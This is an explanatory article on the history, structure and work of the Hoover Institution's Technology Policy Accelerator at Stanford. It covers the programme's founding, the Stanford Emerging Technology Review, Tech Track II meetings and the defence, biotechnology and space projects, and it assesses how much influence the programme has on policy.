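# The Hoover Institution's Technology Policy Accelerator: Founding, Mission and Place within Hoover

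## What is the Technology Policy Accelerator, and where does it sit within Hoover and Stanford?

The Technology Policy Accelerator (TPA) is a research and outreach programme of the Hoover Institution, a public policy institute within Stanford University in California. Its scholars study emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence, robotics and synthetic biology. They try to explain to people in government and business how these technologies may affect national security, the economy and the balance of power between countries. The political scientist Amy Zegart leads the programme, which the Hoover Institution officially launched on 16 June 2025.

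The Hoover Institution describes the TPA's work as research and "insights" for government and business leaders, meant to help them seize opportunities, limit risks and advance American interests and values. The name can mislead, because an accelerator in Silicon Valley usually takes in young companies for a few months and gives them money, advice and introductions to investors. The TPA's staff and publications fit Hoover's description. The Hoover Institution's *Program Management Team* lists programme managers, a programme assistant and research assistants, none of whom has the task of funding or coaching start-ups. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) appeared in Hoover's TPA White Paper Series. Zegart insists that the TPA is about action as well as analysis, but the actions she lists are quarterly gatherings, podcasts and conversations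 with leaders.

### The Hoover Institution

Herbert Hoover, a Stanford graduate who later became US president, founded the institution in 1919 as a library. It still keeps a large library and archives, but it is better known for its resident scholars, called fellows, who work on economics, security, history and government. It has offices on the Stanford campus and in Washington, DC.

The Hoover Institution's declared principles go back to its founder. In its 2025 annual report, *Why American Leadership Matters*, the director and the board chair list them as personal freedom, peace, free enterprise and representative government. Outsiders commonly call Hoover conservative. *Condoleezza Rice, Faculty Senate talk structure of Hoover, relationship with Stanford* (2021), in the student newspaper The Stanford Daily, and *Stanford’s Hoover Institution launches new effort on ‘emerging technologies’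 and policy*, in The College Fix, both describe it as a "conservative think tank".

Condoleezza Rice, Hoover's director and a former secretary of state under George W. Bush, has disputed part of this. She told Stanford professors in January 2021 that Hoover "has a view", but that its values are neither Republican nor Democratic. She said that fellows had donated roughly equal sums to the two parties and named some who had served Democratic presidents, including Zegart, who worked in the Clinton administration. This is decent evidence that Hoover is not an arm of one party, but weaker evidence about its ideology. Rice partly conceded this when she said that even if one calls personal freedom and private enterprise conservative values, they are "not far out there".

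The principles do bear on technology. At a Hoover event on AI and democracy in September 2024, Rice placed herself in the "run hard and fast" camp and asked for light regulation while people work out what is happening. In the annual report, Hoover says its scholars aim for a markets-oriented framework for AI that keeps the United States in the lead. The TPA's work will probably start from the premise that American technological leadership is good, which the TPA states in its own description.

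### Who governs Hoover

Hoover is part of Stanford but has its own board and donors and a good deal of independence. Its director reports to the president of the university, according to Stanford University's *Stanford’s relationship to the Hoover Institution highlights Faculty Senate discussion* (2021). According to Stanford University's *Condoleezza Rice to lead Stanford’s Hoover Institution*, Marc Tessier-Lavigne, then the university's president, announced Rice's appointment as director in 2020 after a search by a ten-member committee, and welcomed her to the university's executive leadership team. Rice had been Stanford's provost (its chief academic officer) from 1993 to 1999. She was still Hoover's director in the autumn of 2026.

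Hoover has a director and a Board of Overseers, which had 122 members when Rice was appointed. Stanford's president and the chair of the university's Board of Trustees sit on the board because of the offices they hold. Hoover is most separate from Stanford in its funding. Rice put the university's contribution at less than 2 per cent of Hoover's operating budget, mostly for buildings.

Hoover's closest tie to Stanford is through its fellows. Senior fellows are at the core of Hoover's internal governance, and Rice told the professors in 2021 that 66 per cent of senior fellows held tenure in Stanford departments. Another 14 per cent had held tenure at comparable universities before coming to Hoover. Below them are research fellows on fixed terms, postdoctoral scholars and visiting fellows, many of whom have just left government. A "joint" senior fellow also has a full post elsewhere in Stanford,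 while a "courtesy" title means a looser affiliation.

Zegart, who heads the TPA, holds positions both at Hoover and elsewhere at Stanford, so it makes little sense to class her as belonging to only one. She is a joint senior fellow at Hoover, a professor of political science by courtesy, a senior fellow at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies, and an associate director of the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI). Persis Drell, then the provost, made the same point about Hoover's scholars in general when she told colleagues in October 2020 that "they are, in fact, us".

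### The TPA among Hoover's programmes

The TPA is best understood as an umbrella. Hoover places six initiatives under it:

- the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (SETR), a regular report that explains ten technologies to policymakers
- Accelerating Defense Tech Innovation
- Bio-Strategies and Leadership
- Leadership for Responsible Space Policy
- Tech Track II, an annual closed meeting of officials, executives and academics
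- Nerds of the Roundtable

The Tech Futures Lab, a foresight project that Hoover announced in 2026, also uses TPA staff.

Hoover's listings make this structure hard to see. The Hoover Institution's *Research Programs* lists about fifty current programmes, with separate entries for SETR, Tech Track II, the Tech Futures Lab and the defence and space projects, but none for the TPA. The Hoover Institution's *Technology, AI & Innovation* lists the TPA beside SETR and Tech Track II as if the three were equals. The annual report is clearer, stating that the TPA "spearheads" SETR and houses the projects on space, defence and bioscience.

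Several other Hoover groups work on technology but are not part of the TPA. One is the National Security, Technology, and Law Working Group, which the Harvard law professor Jack Goldsmith chairs. Hoover says it studies surveillance, cybersecurity, drones and autonomous weapons, and how governments can use technology for defence while keeping within the constitution. The group seems to have stopped work. Hoover's catalogue lists current programmes alphabetically, followed by a second alphabetical list of what look like closed ones, and Goldsmith's group is in the second list.

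Philip Zelikow, a Hoover senior fellow, is also working on hostile uses of AI, separately from the Accelerator. He leads the Hoover Workshops on Urgent Security Choices and wrote *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation. It argues that the United States and its allies should start building a coalition to respond when bad actors use AI as a weapon. According to Hoover's summary, it also calls for governments to have their own means of testing powerful open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) before release.

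On 2 December 2026 Hoover published another report by Zelikow, written "on behalf of a Hoover team" after private workshops with leading AI companies and governments. According to the Hoover Institution's *New Hoover Report Outlines a Near-Term Agenda to Rebuild Trust*, he asks companies to sponsor an independent non-profit institute that would pool engineering practice, and asks the government to make its review of new models more transparent. He thinks there is no time to wait for formal federal regulation. The report continues the work of the earlier workshops, and I would not credit it to the TPA. It also gives government a more active role than Rice's "run hard and fast" remark might suggest, so Hoover's fellows evidently do not all take the same position on AI.

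Another programme, "US, China, and the World", covers research security, which means protecting American science from foreign interference. Glenn Tiffert and Elizabeth Economy co-chair it. Tiffert's team is building Argus, a data platform that American researchers can use to check whether a proposed collaboration abroad carries security risks. Argus grew out of a $17.5 million National Science Foundation award that Texas A&M University leads.

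The programmes are divided more by people than by subject. In early 2025, for example, Zegart published a study of the researchers behind the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and found that most had few ties to the United States. The study's topic would also have suited Tiffert's programme or, with a different emphasis, Zelikow's. The subject of a Hoover publication on AI is therefore a poor guide to whether the TPA produced it, and the named author and programme are better guides.

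### The ties to Engineering and HAI

The TPA's firmest institutional link to the rest of Stanford is SETR. The Hoover Institution says it leads the review with Stanford's School of Engineering and HAI, and elsewhere calls it "a campus-wide initiative housed under" the TPA. The two descriptions are consistent if all three share leadership of the review while the TPA, as part of Hoover, administers it.

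Hoover needed the partners for their technical expertise. When Rice announced SETR in 2022, she said that Hoover's people knew how to bring ideas to policymakers but could not explain what was going on in nanotechnology (*Hoover Institution announces creation of The Stanford Emerging Technology Review*, The Stanford Daily). Jennifer Widom, then dean of engineering, became a co-chair of the project with Rice, Zegart and the economist John B. Taylor. Fei-Fei Li, the computer scientist who co-founded HAI, went to Washington with Rice and Zegart to present SETR's 2025 edition.

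Hoover describes this shared leadership for SETR, not for the TPA as a whole. In the other projects, the link to the science departments depends more on individual appointments. Drew Endy, for example, leads the bioscience project as a Hoover science fellow and teaches bioengineering at Stanford.

### The Faculty Senate dispute

Some Stanford professors have long disliked having Hoover on campus. Rice told the Faculty Senate, the professors' representative body, that she had counted about 14 faculty resolutions on Hoover and at least six committees to study it.

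The most recent major dispute between Stanford faculty and Hoover began during the pandemic. Scott Atlas, a radiologist and Hoover senior fellow, was advising President Trump on COVID-19 and denied that masks worked. In September 2020, more than 100 professors signed a letter started by David Palumbo-Liu, a professor of comparative literature. They linked statements like Atlas's to what they saw as Hoover's predetermined point of view, which they thought incompatible with a university's open search for knowledge. Stanford's Faculty Senate condemned Atlas's conduct in November and discussed Hoover itself at two meetings in early 2021.

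At the second, on 11 February, Palumbo-Liu and three colleagues asked the Senate to set up a committee to review the whole relationship. They questioned the accuracy of what Hoover fellows had published on COVID-19, and the psychiatrist David Spiegel said that misinformation from non-experts had damaged Stanford's reputation. The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate votes to put University Provost, Hoover Director in charge* (2021) cites the legal scholar Richard Epstein, a Hoover fellow, who predicted in March 2020 that about 5,000 Americans would die at most. Almost 500,000 had died by the time of the debate. They also questioned Hoover's neutrality. Stephen Monismith, an engineer, contrasted Hoover's stated aim of limiting government intrusion with the Freeman Spogli Institute, which disclaims ideological commitments. Palumbo-Liu acknowledged that many fellows benefited the university through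 their research and teaching.

Rice had answered the charge of partisanship two weeks earlier by comparing Hoover's values to the commitment to gender equity at Stanford's Clayman Institute. Now she said she would gladly work on closer cooperation with the university but would not accept a measure meant to silence fellows. Drell also opposed the committee. She said the rules governing Hoover's relationship with Stanford were already written down, and that she received demands to censure all sorts of Stanford professors, so this was "not just a Hoover issue".

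Drell's second point seems to me the better one. The critics were asking whether Hoover's output meets a university's standards, and written rules of governance don't settle that. But most of their examples were statements by individual fellows, and academic freedom protects a professor's bad predictions in any department. Many senators also counted the proposal's unclear remit against it. Palumbo-Liu later wrote, in The Stanford Daily's *A Tragic Day at the Senate*, that the critics had deliberately let the committee choose what to study, that its advice would have bound nobody, and that this amounted to "a blank check".

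John Etchemendy, a philosopher and former provost, then moved an amendment that replaced the committee with a joint report from Drell and Rice on increasing interaction between Hoover and the university. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate seeks future report on increased collaboration* (2021) reports that three-quarters of the senators backed the resulting resolution and describes the vote as an expression of confidence in Rice. Spiegel instead took the vote to mean "Leave us alone. We'll take care of it."

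Drell and Rice reported back in February 2022. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate details increased interaction with Hoover Institution, grading changes* (2022) reports that about 70 people had attended three dinners between senators and Hoover fellows. Rice also announced plans for a science fellows programme. She explained that social scientists and business and law professors knew Hoover fairly well, "but scientists don't know us very well", as quoted in The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate and Hoover work to repair relationship* (2022).

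SETR and the TPA both bring scientists into Hoover's work, but neither Hoover nor Stanford links them to that remark. Rice had also listed technology among Hoover's research priorities in January 2021, before the Senate asked for any report. The dispute may have made links with the science departments more welcome, but there is no good evidence that it produced the TPA.

The argument over Hoover continued in May 2023, when the Faculty Senate debated a resolution against two Hoover overseers, the Fox News co-founder Rupert Murdoch and the investor Rebekah Mercer. The Senate had no power to remove them, and so many members left during the debate that it could not hold a vote, according to The Stanford Daily's *Faculty Senate divided* (2023). The Senate later declined to rescind its censure of Atlas. In October 2025, it decided that it has no power to condemn or rebuke individuals, though it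 can still vote no confidence in senior leaders. Stanford University's *Faculty Senate votes against power to condemn or rebuke* (2025) traces that decision to the Atlas case. James Landay, a co-director of HAI, was among those who said the Senate had used the power sparingly, noting that it had done so only twice in its history.

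## How and when did Hoover set it up?

Most of the Technology Policy Accelerator (TPA) existed before Hoover gave it that name. Hoover held its first Tech Track II symposium in 2019, launched a working group in 2021 and published the first SETR report in 2023. It was using the TPA name by December 2024 and officially launched the program six months later, in 2025.

### The 2021 working group

The oldest part of the TPA is Tech Track II. Its first symposium took place on 22 and 23 May 2019, according to the Hoover Institution's *News & Press*. Dozens of Hoover scholars, entrepreneurs and defence experts discussed the "often rocky relationship" between Silicon Valley and the Department of Defense.

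Rice became Hoover's director in September 2020. In spring 2021 Hoover launched the Technology, Economics, and Governance Working Group, with Zegart and John B. Taylor as co-chairs. Taylor specializes in monetary policy and served as an undersecretary of the Treasury under George W. Bush.

The Hoover Institution introduced the group at an online retreat that spring, where Taylor and Zegart spoke with John Chambers, head of JC2 Ventures, and General David Goldfein, a former Air Force chief of staff. This was probably the 22 April panel described in the Hoover Institution's *From the Board Room to the Sit Room* (2021), which had the same four speakers. The group seems to have started a little earlier, because the Hoover Institution's *Understanding the Effects of Technology on Economics and Governance* quotes a text that Taylor and Zegart wrote for the group on 29 March. They argued that the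 United States should keep its lead in innovation for the sake of education and health care as well as competition with China.

The group's agenda was very broad. In its Hoover Institution statement of purpose, the group asks how American innovation can thrive against a rising China, who protects citizens and companies in cyberspace, what privacy means when data are everywhere, and how free speech and democracy can survive fast-moving disinformation. It planned to do original research, use it in workshops with business and government leaders, and then develop recommendations for every level of government.

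The same statement promises "facts and objective analysis", but the co-chairs had already reached some conclusions. In the launch announcement, Taylor and Zegart warned that heavy-handed regulation of big technology firms could hold back innovation and badly disrupt markets and prices. They also called for market-based policies at home and joint research with allies. Rice's statement was more balanced. She said freedom and prosperity required the United States to keep its technological edge, but also that social media, AI and gene manipulation were "placing stress on our nation's 250-year-old institutions".

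On 6 May 2022 the Hoover Institution held private roundtables at which technology executives, investors and security experts met Anne Neuberger, then the deputy national security advisor for cyber and emerging technology. Afterwards the working group committed to keep bringing Silicon Valley and the National Security Council together. It was also drawing in scientists such as the bioengineer Drew Endy, who contributed a piece on synthetic biology and democracy in August 2022.

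### The Stanford Emerging Technology Review

In December 2022, Hoover traced the idea for SETR to the Tech Track II symposium of 1 December 2021, which it said had shown the need for a single guide to the policy consequences of research at Stanford. The Stanford Daily similarly credited the working group and earlier symposiums.

Rice told a different story at the TPA's launch in 2025, according to the Hoover Institution's transcript. Several years earlier, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia had visited Hoover and listened to Stanford scientists describe their fields. At the end he asked how he could keep up when everything was changing so fast. Rice said Zegart then had an "aha moment" about Hoover's role as a convener.

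The two accounts are compatible, since Warner's question is the one SETR is meant to answer. Warner also gave a keynote speech when SETR's contributors presented the first report in Washington in January 2024. But the 2022 account is better evidence for how SETR began, because Rice told her story years later, at a celebration, and gave no date for Warner's visit.

Rice announced SETR on 30 November 2022, at the reception after that year's Tech Track II symposium. She argued there had to be "some translation" between the speed of change in Silicon Valley and the way Washington acts. One guest, General Charles Q. Brown Jr., then the Air Force's chief of staff, agreed. He told The Stanford Daily that "we don't know what we don't know", and estimated that about 80 per cent of the research and development driving technology happens outside the Department of Defense.

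Hoover planned to publish the first report in autumn 2023, with a Stanford faculty member responsible for each of ten fields. Herbert Lin, a Hoover fellow who works on cyber policy, ran the operation. The 157-page report came out on schedule, and 75 faculty members contributed to the discussions behind it, according to The Stanford Daily's *Hoover Institution and School of Engineering launch emerging technology review* (2023).

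Sources disagree on SETR's exact launch date. The Hoover Institution's 2024 annual report says SETR launched in October 2023, but also describes a launch event on 15 November at which Rice talked with the investor Marc Andreessen. The Stanford Daily dates the report to November and the event to 14 November. Hoover most likely finished or released the report in October and held the launch event in mid-November.

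There may have been an event on each of the two November days, since the Hoover Institution later counted two Stanford launches for SETR, with more than 750 participants. But in both accounts, Stanford's president, Richard Saller, spoke alongside the contributors on robotics and materials science, which suggests that there was only one event and that one of the dates is wrong. Both dates fall in autumn 2023.

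Rice then promoted SETR to the press. That December, she told reporters at Stanford that an earlier generation of policy experts and scientists had worked together on the dangers of the nuclear era, and that the new technologies required similar teamwork, according to Axios' *Stanford aims to help policy makers prepare for AI, robotics and more* (2023).

### The science fellowships

In February 2022, nine months before she announced SETR, Rice told the Faculty Senate that she planned a programme for science fellows. Hoover's 2024 annual report introduces the fellowship as new and describes it as support for leading scientists who study the policy implications of frontier technologies. The annual report gives no start date, but it covers events from September 2023 to October 2024, so Hoover probably created the fellowships around the time of the first SETR report or in the year after it.

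SETR seems to have helped Hoover find the fellows. Endy, the roboticist Allison Okamura and the space engineer Simone D'Amico were all on the SETR faculty council that Hoover named in December 2022. By spring 2025, Hoover described all three as science fellows. At the TPA's launch, Rice said that Hoover's people were mostly not scientists but had "begun to borrow scientists" from the rest of the university.

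### When did the TPA begin?

In late 2023, Hoover still presented this work publicly under the working group's name, naming the group as host of the fifth Tech Track II symposium on 28 November. In a newsletter from early 2024, Hoover introduced Zegart as co-chair of the working group and of SETR, and did not mention an accelerator. It held meetings on space that February and on semiconductors that May under SETR's name.

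Hoover was using the new name by 16 December 2024, when it published a notice that the TPA had hosted the sixth symposium. The name may date from October, because Hoover's review of 2024 credits the TPA with an interview that month with D'Amico about the risk that satellites and debris will make orbits unusable. But Hoover wrote the review after the December symposium and could have applied the new name to earlier work, and its text of the interview does not mention the TPA.

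The TPA's first newsletter came out in spring 2025. Zegart wrote in it that the programme was "moving into high gear" and promised news of its work on intelligence, space, biotechnology and defence. By then the programme had also produced a podcast series with the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York. When Martin Giles, the TPA's assistant director, opened the launch event that June, he called the TPA a "relatively new" initiative and invited the guests to reflect on what it had achieved.

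Hoover began using the TPA's name in late 2024 and officially launched the programme on 16 June 2025. Hoover does not seem to have published a founding document or the date of a formal decision, so the exact founding date is unclear.

### Did the TPA replace the working group?

The TPA probably succeeded the working group, although Hoover does not seem to have announced the change. Tech Track II is good evidence for this, because its host changed from the working group to the TPA while the event and its main organiser, Zegart, stayed the same. The working group's old web address now opens a Hoover page about the TPA that is almost identical to Hoover's *Technology Policy Accelerator*. On Hoover's page for Tech Track II, the letters "TEG" appear just before the TPA's entry and look like a leftover from the working group's initials.

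Taylor's biography is evidence to the contrary, since in November 2026 it still listed him as the working group's co-chair. I think this is weak evidence, because the biography calls one of his books his "latest" and, in the next sentence, a different one his "most recent", so Hoover has evidently not revised it carefully. Zegart's biography on the same page says that she leads the TPA and doesn't mention the working group. These facts would also fit a dormant group that still has co-chairs in name, but there is little sign of a second, active programme.

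The focus narrowed between the 2021 group and the TPA. The 2021 group had an economist, Taylor, as co-chair and asked about monopoly power, privacy and free speech. The TPA's page lists only Zegart under leadership, and its mission statement is about emerging technology and its geopolitical implications. Taylor was still a co-chair of SETR when its first report appeared, so he did not drop out when the work turned towards science. But economics is no longer in the programme's name or represented in its listed leadership, so the TPA is better described as a replacement for the earlier group than as the same group renamed.

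### The launch on 16 June 2025

Hoover launched the accelerator at an evening reception on the Monday after Stanford's graduation weekend. Giles welcomed scientists, entrepreneurs, venture capitalists, lawyers and diplomats based in the Bay Area, while postdoctoral researchers demonstrated technology, including a four-legged robot. Stanford's provost, Jenny Martinez, attended with the dean of research, David Studdert, and the dean of engineering, Jennifer Widom. Their attendance shows goodwill from the university, and Widom was already a partner through SETR, but none of the three gave a speech.

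Rice restated the TPA's mission of helping leaders in business and government, and called the approach "science first", on the theory that people who understand the science make better policy. She said the programme was called an accelerator because it was meant to speed up research on technology policy, as well as contact within Silicon Valley and between Silicon Valley and Washington.

Much of her speech defended university research. She said the United States had relied on universities for fundamental research since the 1940s, an arrangement she credited to the engineer and science administrator Vannevar Bush, and she worried that people in Washington no longer understood its value. Companies could not take over, she argued, because fundamental research depends on people who simply want to know how something works. "There is no plan B," she said. The speech gave the TPA a second purpose,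 arguing for research universities like Stanford, which its mission statement does not mention. Although the argument may be sound, Stanford has an obvious interest in it.

Zegart based a project called "From Lab to Launch" on the argument. It would gather data on what federal funding of university research has contributed to innovation. She also announced a series of "contrarian" white papers on where "the herd" is likely to be wrong. Projects on robotics and open-source intelligence (intelligence drawn from public information) were to follow, according to the Hoover Institution's announcement.

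Her account of how the TPA would work was informal. She told the guests that if Hoover fed them well and introduced them to one another, good results would follow, and added, "That's the theory of change." She said that she privately measured success by the mix of disciplines in the TPA's corridor, where by then as many physicists as political scientists worked. This was partly a joke, but the measure shows who is in the building, not whether policy improves. She also claimed that no institution in the world was better placed for the task. She acknowledged that many universities and think tanks have similar programmes, but she based her claim on Stanford's faculty and location and did not compare the TPA with any of them.

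Almost everything known about the evening comes from Hoover. Stanford University's *Hoover Institution launches Technology Policy Accelerator to guide U.S. innovation* reprints Hoover's announcement. A few sentences attributed to Rice and Zegart in the announcement do not appear in Hoover's transcript, so the transcript is the safer source for what they said on stage.

### Rice and Zegart

Rice has been closely involved at each step. She issued a statement for the working group in 2021, announced SETR in 2022 and became a co-chair of it, and gave the main speech at the TPA's launch. Co-chairing a programme's main publication is a larger commitment than speaking at a launch, which Hoover directors presumably do often.

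Rice's partnership with Zegart also predates these events, though not their time at Stanford. In 2018 they published *Political Risk*, a book on how businesses and other organisations can anticipate global insecurity. This was a year before the first Tech Track II symposium and before Rice became Hoover's director.

In early 2025 they wrote an opinion article for Fox News about DeepSeek's AI model, which had reportedly cost far less than American ones. They urged Americans to treat it as "game on, not game over". They also argued that universities can pursue basic research that takes decades to yield benefits and has no product in sight. Rice repeated this argument at the launch a few months later.

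At a reception, Rice credited Zegart with the idea for the TPA, and Zegart replied that Rice was "the accelerator in the Tech Policy Accelerator" and had made all of it possible. These compliments fit the record. Zegart co-chaired the working group, helped run the symposiums and now directs the TPA, while Rice has used her position to announce the projects and present them to officials and the press.

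Rice is still Hoover's director, and the TPA has so far worked only under her. Fox News Radio's *Dr. Condoleezza Rice One-On-One With Guy Benson* (2026) introduced her as director on 12 November 2026, as did the Hoover Institution's *Inside Hoover’s 2026 Fall Retreat* (2026) on 23 November.

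## How does it try to connect technologists with policymakers?

The TPA explains new technologies to officials in plain language and brings officials together with scientists, executives and investors, often in private. Some of its scholars also recommend policies.

### The mission

The Hoover Institution says the TPA's mission is to help government and business leaders understand emerging technology and its geopolitical implications, so that they can "seize opportunities, mitigate risks, and advance American interests and values". Much of this mission comes from the 2021 working group, which addressed the same two audiences, also spoke of opportunities and risks, and was already concerned about competition with China.

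The working group's aims were broader than the TPA's, though. In the group's statement of purpose, the Hoover Institution said that new technologies could reduce poverty and treat disease worldwide, and promised to look for ways of governing them that would benefit "the nation and the world". The TPA's mission mentions only American interests. It also leaves out the group's questions about the role of government and the responsibilities of companies, and its plan to develop policy recommendations.

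The new wording probably exaggerates the change in outlook. The 2021 group also asked which technologies and policies the United States needed for its own prosperity, security and freedom. When the TPA launched in June 2025, Hoover described its mission more neutrally as support for "more informed policymaking", without the phrase about American interests. What TPA scholars tell officials shows better than either text how much they inform and how much they advocate.

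### Explaining the science

The TPA informs officials mainly through SETR. Stanford scientists supply the technical content for the ten fields it covers, and Hoover scholars help work out the policy consequences. For example, Drew Endy created the biology content, and Herbert Lin, a physicist who directs SETR, wrote about themes that run across the fields. According to the Hoover Institution, each chapter covers a field's basic concepts, recent advances, likely developments over the next few years, and technical, legal and regulatory issues.

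SETR's contributors also present shorter versions of the material in briefings for officials, boot camps for congressional staff, workshops with industry, and roundtables with journalists and allied countries. For the wider public, there are short videos and a podcast, *The Interconnect*, in which a scientist and a policy expert discuss the same technology.

The 2025 edition is a good example of the process. Almost one hundred scholars from forty Stanford departments and institutes contributed to it. The TPA previewed it for about fifty officials, executives and academics at Tech Track II in December 2024, according to the Hoover Institution, and released it in February 2025. On 25 February, Rice, Zegart and several contributors presented it in a Senate office building, hosted by Senators Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat.

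The transcript of that event, Hoover Institution's *Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2025* (2025), illustrates how the scientists explain their work. Microsoft had just announced an advance in quantum computing, and Zegart asked Mark Horowitz, who chairs Stanford's electrical engineering department, what to make of it. He called it "truly impressive", but said Microsoft had only shown that a physical effect exists and still had to build something reliable with it. One guest thought Google had already built a machine with 1,000 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer. Horowitz doubted this and put Google's chips at about 100. He added that the number of qubits means little without the error rate, because a machine that gets 1 per cent of its operations wrong can perform only about a hundred of them before the result becomes useless.

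Another guest asked why electric cars don't recharge themselves as they drive. Horowitz explained that they recover some energy when braking, but that perpetual motion machines are physically impossible. The question was very basic for a specialist of his rank, but SETR exists to let people in Washington ask such questions.

According to the Hoover Institution, the contributors also took the report to members of Congress, the National Security Council, the White House science office, the State Department, the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. The next day, several contributors discussed it at the Council on Foreign Relations.

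Speakers at the Senate event also did a good deal of advocacy. Zegart told the audience that SETR's "ask" was "How can we help?", but she ended by urging Congress to support national computing power for research. She said Princeton had drawn on its endowment to buy 300 advanced Nvidia chips in the same year that Meta announced it was buying 350,000. Rice asked the audience to remember universities' contributions when thinking about federal funding.

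Lin argued that more foreign graduates should be able to stay in the country, and complained that once they have their PhDs "we go out of our way to kick them out". This seems exaggerated. In an article summarised in the TPA's newsletter that June, Norbert Holtkamp, a science fellow who also opposes restrictions on foreign students, estimated that about 77 per cent of foreign graduates stay to work in the United States.

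Rice and Zegart launched the 2026 edition at the US Capitol on 28 January 2026, with Senators Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican. According to the Hoover Institution, Rice said at the launch that the report "is not about policy recommendations" and that better understanding would lead to better policy. Her description may fit the report, but the events around it have included policy advocacy. At the same launch, the Hoover fellow Steven Koonin argued for nuclear power and said that the climate threat was "nowhere near existential", a contested judgement about risk that goes well beyond explaining how energy technologies work.

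SETR's organisers start from the view that American leadership in innovation matters, that university research is essential and under threat, and that Stanford is unusually well placed to judge technological trends. Officials can still learn a lot from them about quantum computers or synthetic biology, but should be more careful with what they say about research budgets, because Stanford has its own interest in those budgets.

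Another difficulty is Washington officials' growing focus on AI. Jennifer Widom, the dean of engineering, said at the 2026 launch that when she first discussed SETR with officials there two years earlier, about a third of their questions were about AI. "Now it seems to be 95% AI," she said, and she encouraged the audience to read about biotechnology as well. Lin argues in the chapter on common themes that the ten fields depend on one another, so an audience that cares only about AI will miss much of what SETR is meant to teach.

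### Closed meetings and wargames

Tech Track II tries to connect technologists with policymakers through unclassified, off-the-record meetings chaired by Zegart and H. R. McMaster, a retired general and former national security advisor. The name presumably comes from diplomacy, where "track two" means unofficial talks. The Hoover Institution says the meetings are needed because a cultural divide between Washington and Silicon Valley, made worse by outdated government policies, prevents the United States from making full use of its technology.

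The officials who attend are fairly senior. Those at the 2023 meeting worked for the Pentagon, the Commerce Department, the intelligence agencies and the National Security Council, according to the Hoover Institution. The 2024 meeting took place between Trump's election and his inauguration, and led to briefings for the incoming administration. Participants also discussed the risks of combining AI with synthetic biology, and the difficulty young technology companies have in financing expansion.

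In December 2025, fifty people spent two days discussing topics that included the risks of leaving frontier AI development almost entirely to private companies. According to the Hoover Institution, they also discussed how hard it is for universities to get computing power and talent, and whether American schools and immigration policy will supply enough scientists.

Because the meetings are private, officials can admit what they don't understand and executives can speak freely. General Charles Q. Brown Jr. told The Stanford Daily after the 2022 symposium that he didn't work in technology day to day, and that such events gave everyone "a better appreciation" of it. But outsiders can't check what the participants concluded, whether anyone acted on it, or how far executives and investors use the meetings to promote policies that would help their own companies.

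The Tech Futures Lab, which Hoover announced in February 2026 with a Hewlett Foundation grant, is meant to prepare leaders for technological surprises. Participants will meet in person to develop scenarios, which are detailed accounts of how a technology might change the world. They will also play wargames, in which people typically take the roles of governments or companies and respond to one another's moves. They will then look for vulnerabilities, warning signs and policies that could reduce the risks, though even a good exercise can't show how likely a scenario is. Hoover stresses that private-sector leaders will take part as well as officials. This makes sense because companies now develop many of the technologies, and officials playing alone would have to guess how those companies would behave.

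Nerds of the Roundtable is a monthly series for a younger audience, in which students lead conversations with Hoover fellows and other scholars. Hoover scheduled the first, on the new space race, for September 2026. Later speakers include Zegart on American intelligence and Max Lamparth on AI and trust. The series may help train future policymakers, but does little to reach current ones.

### The defence, biotechnology and space projects

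The defence project tries to help start-ups sell to the military. The Hoover Institution's *Enhancing the Warfighter's Pipeline* describes how many defence start-ups fail in the "valley of death" between a working prototype and a production contract. A start-up that depends on venture capital must reach certain milestones before investors will give it more money, and government funding often doesn't arrive at the right time.

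In *The Warfighter's Pipeline*, Berkenstock and Chung (2025) propose that the government time its innovation awards to match the usual rounds of venture fundraising, and judge the programmes by how many new capabilities reach soldiers in the field. They also say that more innovation money won't be enough unless the officials who run large weapons programmes have a reason to work with young companies. This seems the most important part of their argument, because a well-timed grant only delays a company's difficulties if no one buys its product afterwards.

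The project also advises the companies. *The Defense Tech Playbook*, by Berkenstock and Phillips, is a planning guide for start-ups that want to build for the military. Its stated aim is to sustain the recent growth in the number of these start-ups. This is the closest the TPA comes to the usual meaning of "accelerator", although it offers a guide rather than investment.

The biotechnology project, Bio-Strategies and Leadership, aims to get leaders to treat biology as a strategic field like energy or AI. In April 2026 it brought more than 350 people to Stanford for a summit. According to the Hoover Institution, they saw genetically engineered purple tomatoes and discussed topics such as AI models that design genes.

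Endy, a TPA scientist, also testified before two subcommittees of the House science committee on 5 June 2025. He said that people already use biotechnology to make medicines, foods and fuels, and that it could later help to grow electronics and data storage. He asked Congress to prioritize basic research and tools for biotechnology, arguing that the nation that best understands biology would have "an extraordinary advantage".

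The space project studies satellite traffic, space start-ups and cybersecurity in orbit. In June 2026 the science fellow Simone D'Amico and four Stanford graduate students published recommendations for preventing collisions between satellites. They want the United States to build a civilian system for coordinating space traffic, change its licensing rules so that operators share better data on their satellites' positions, and use AI to track objects and avoid crashes. The Hoover Institution says they also want other countries to adopt American standards through open systems that work together.

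### Does anyone in government use the work?

Hoover's own figures mostly show how widely it has distributed SETR. The Hoover Institution's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) counts 535 copies for members of Congress, 33 "policymaker engagements" and 15,000 downloads. Congress has 535 voting members, so every office probably got a copy, whether or not anyone there wanted or read it. An engagement could be a long briefing or a short conversation. A download is better evidence of interest, but it might come from a student rather than a policymaker. Hoover also reports 3.4 million video and podcast views and 8.3 million social media impressions, an impression being one appearance of a post on someone's screen.

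In a caption in the annual report, Hoover goes further, claiming that SETR and the TPA "impacted policy" through contacts with policymakers and the public, but it doesn't name any policy that changed. To show influence, Hoover would need evidence such as a bill that draws on SETR or an official's account of what they did differently because of a briefing.

Young's remarks at the 2025 launch come closest to showing that SETR influences policymakers. He said that he had "consistently read it since its first publication". This is good evidence that one senator pays attention to the review, but he was hosting the event and didn't credit SETR with changing his mind. Rice noted that Young's interest went back to Endless Frontier, an earlier bill to expand federal research funding, so he probably didn't need much persuading.

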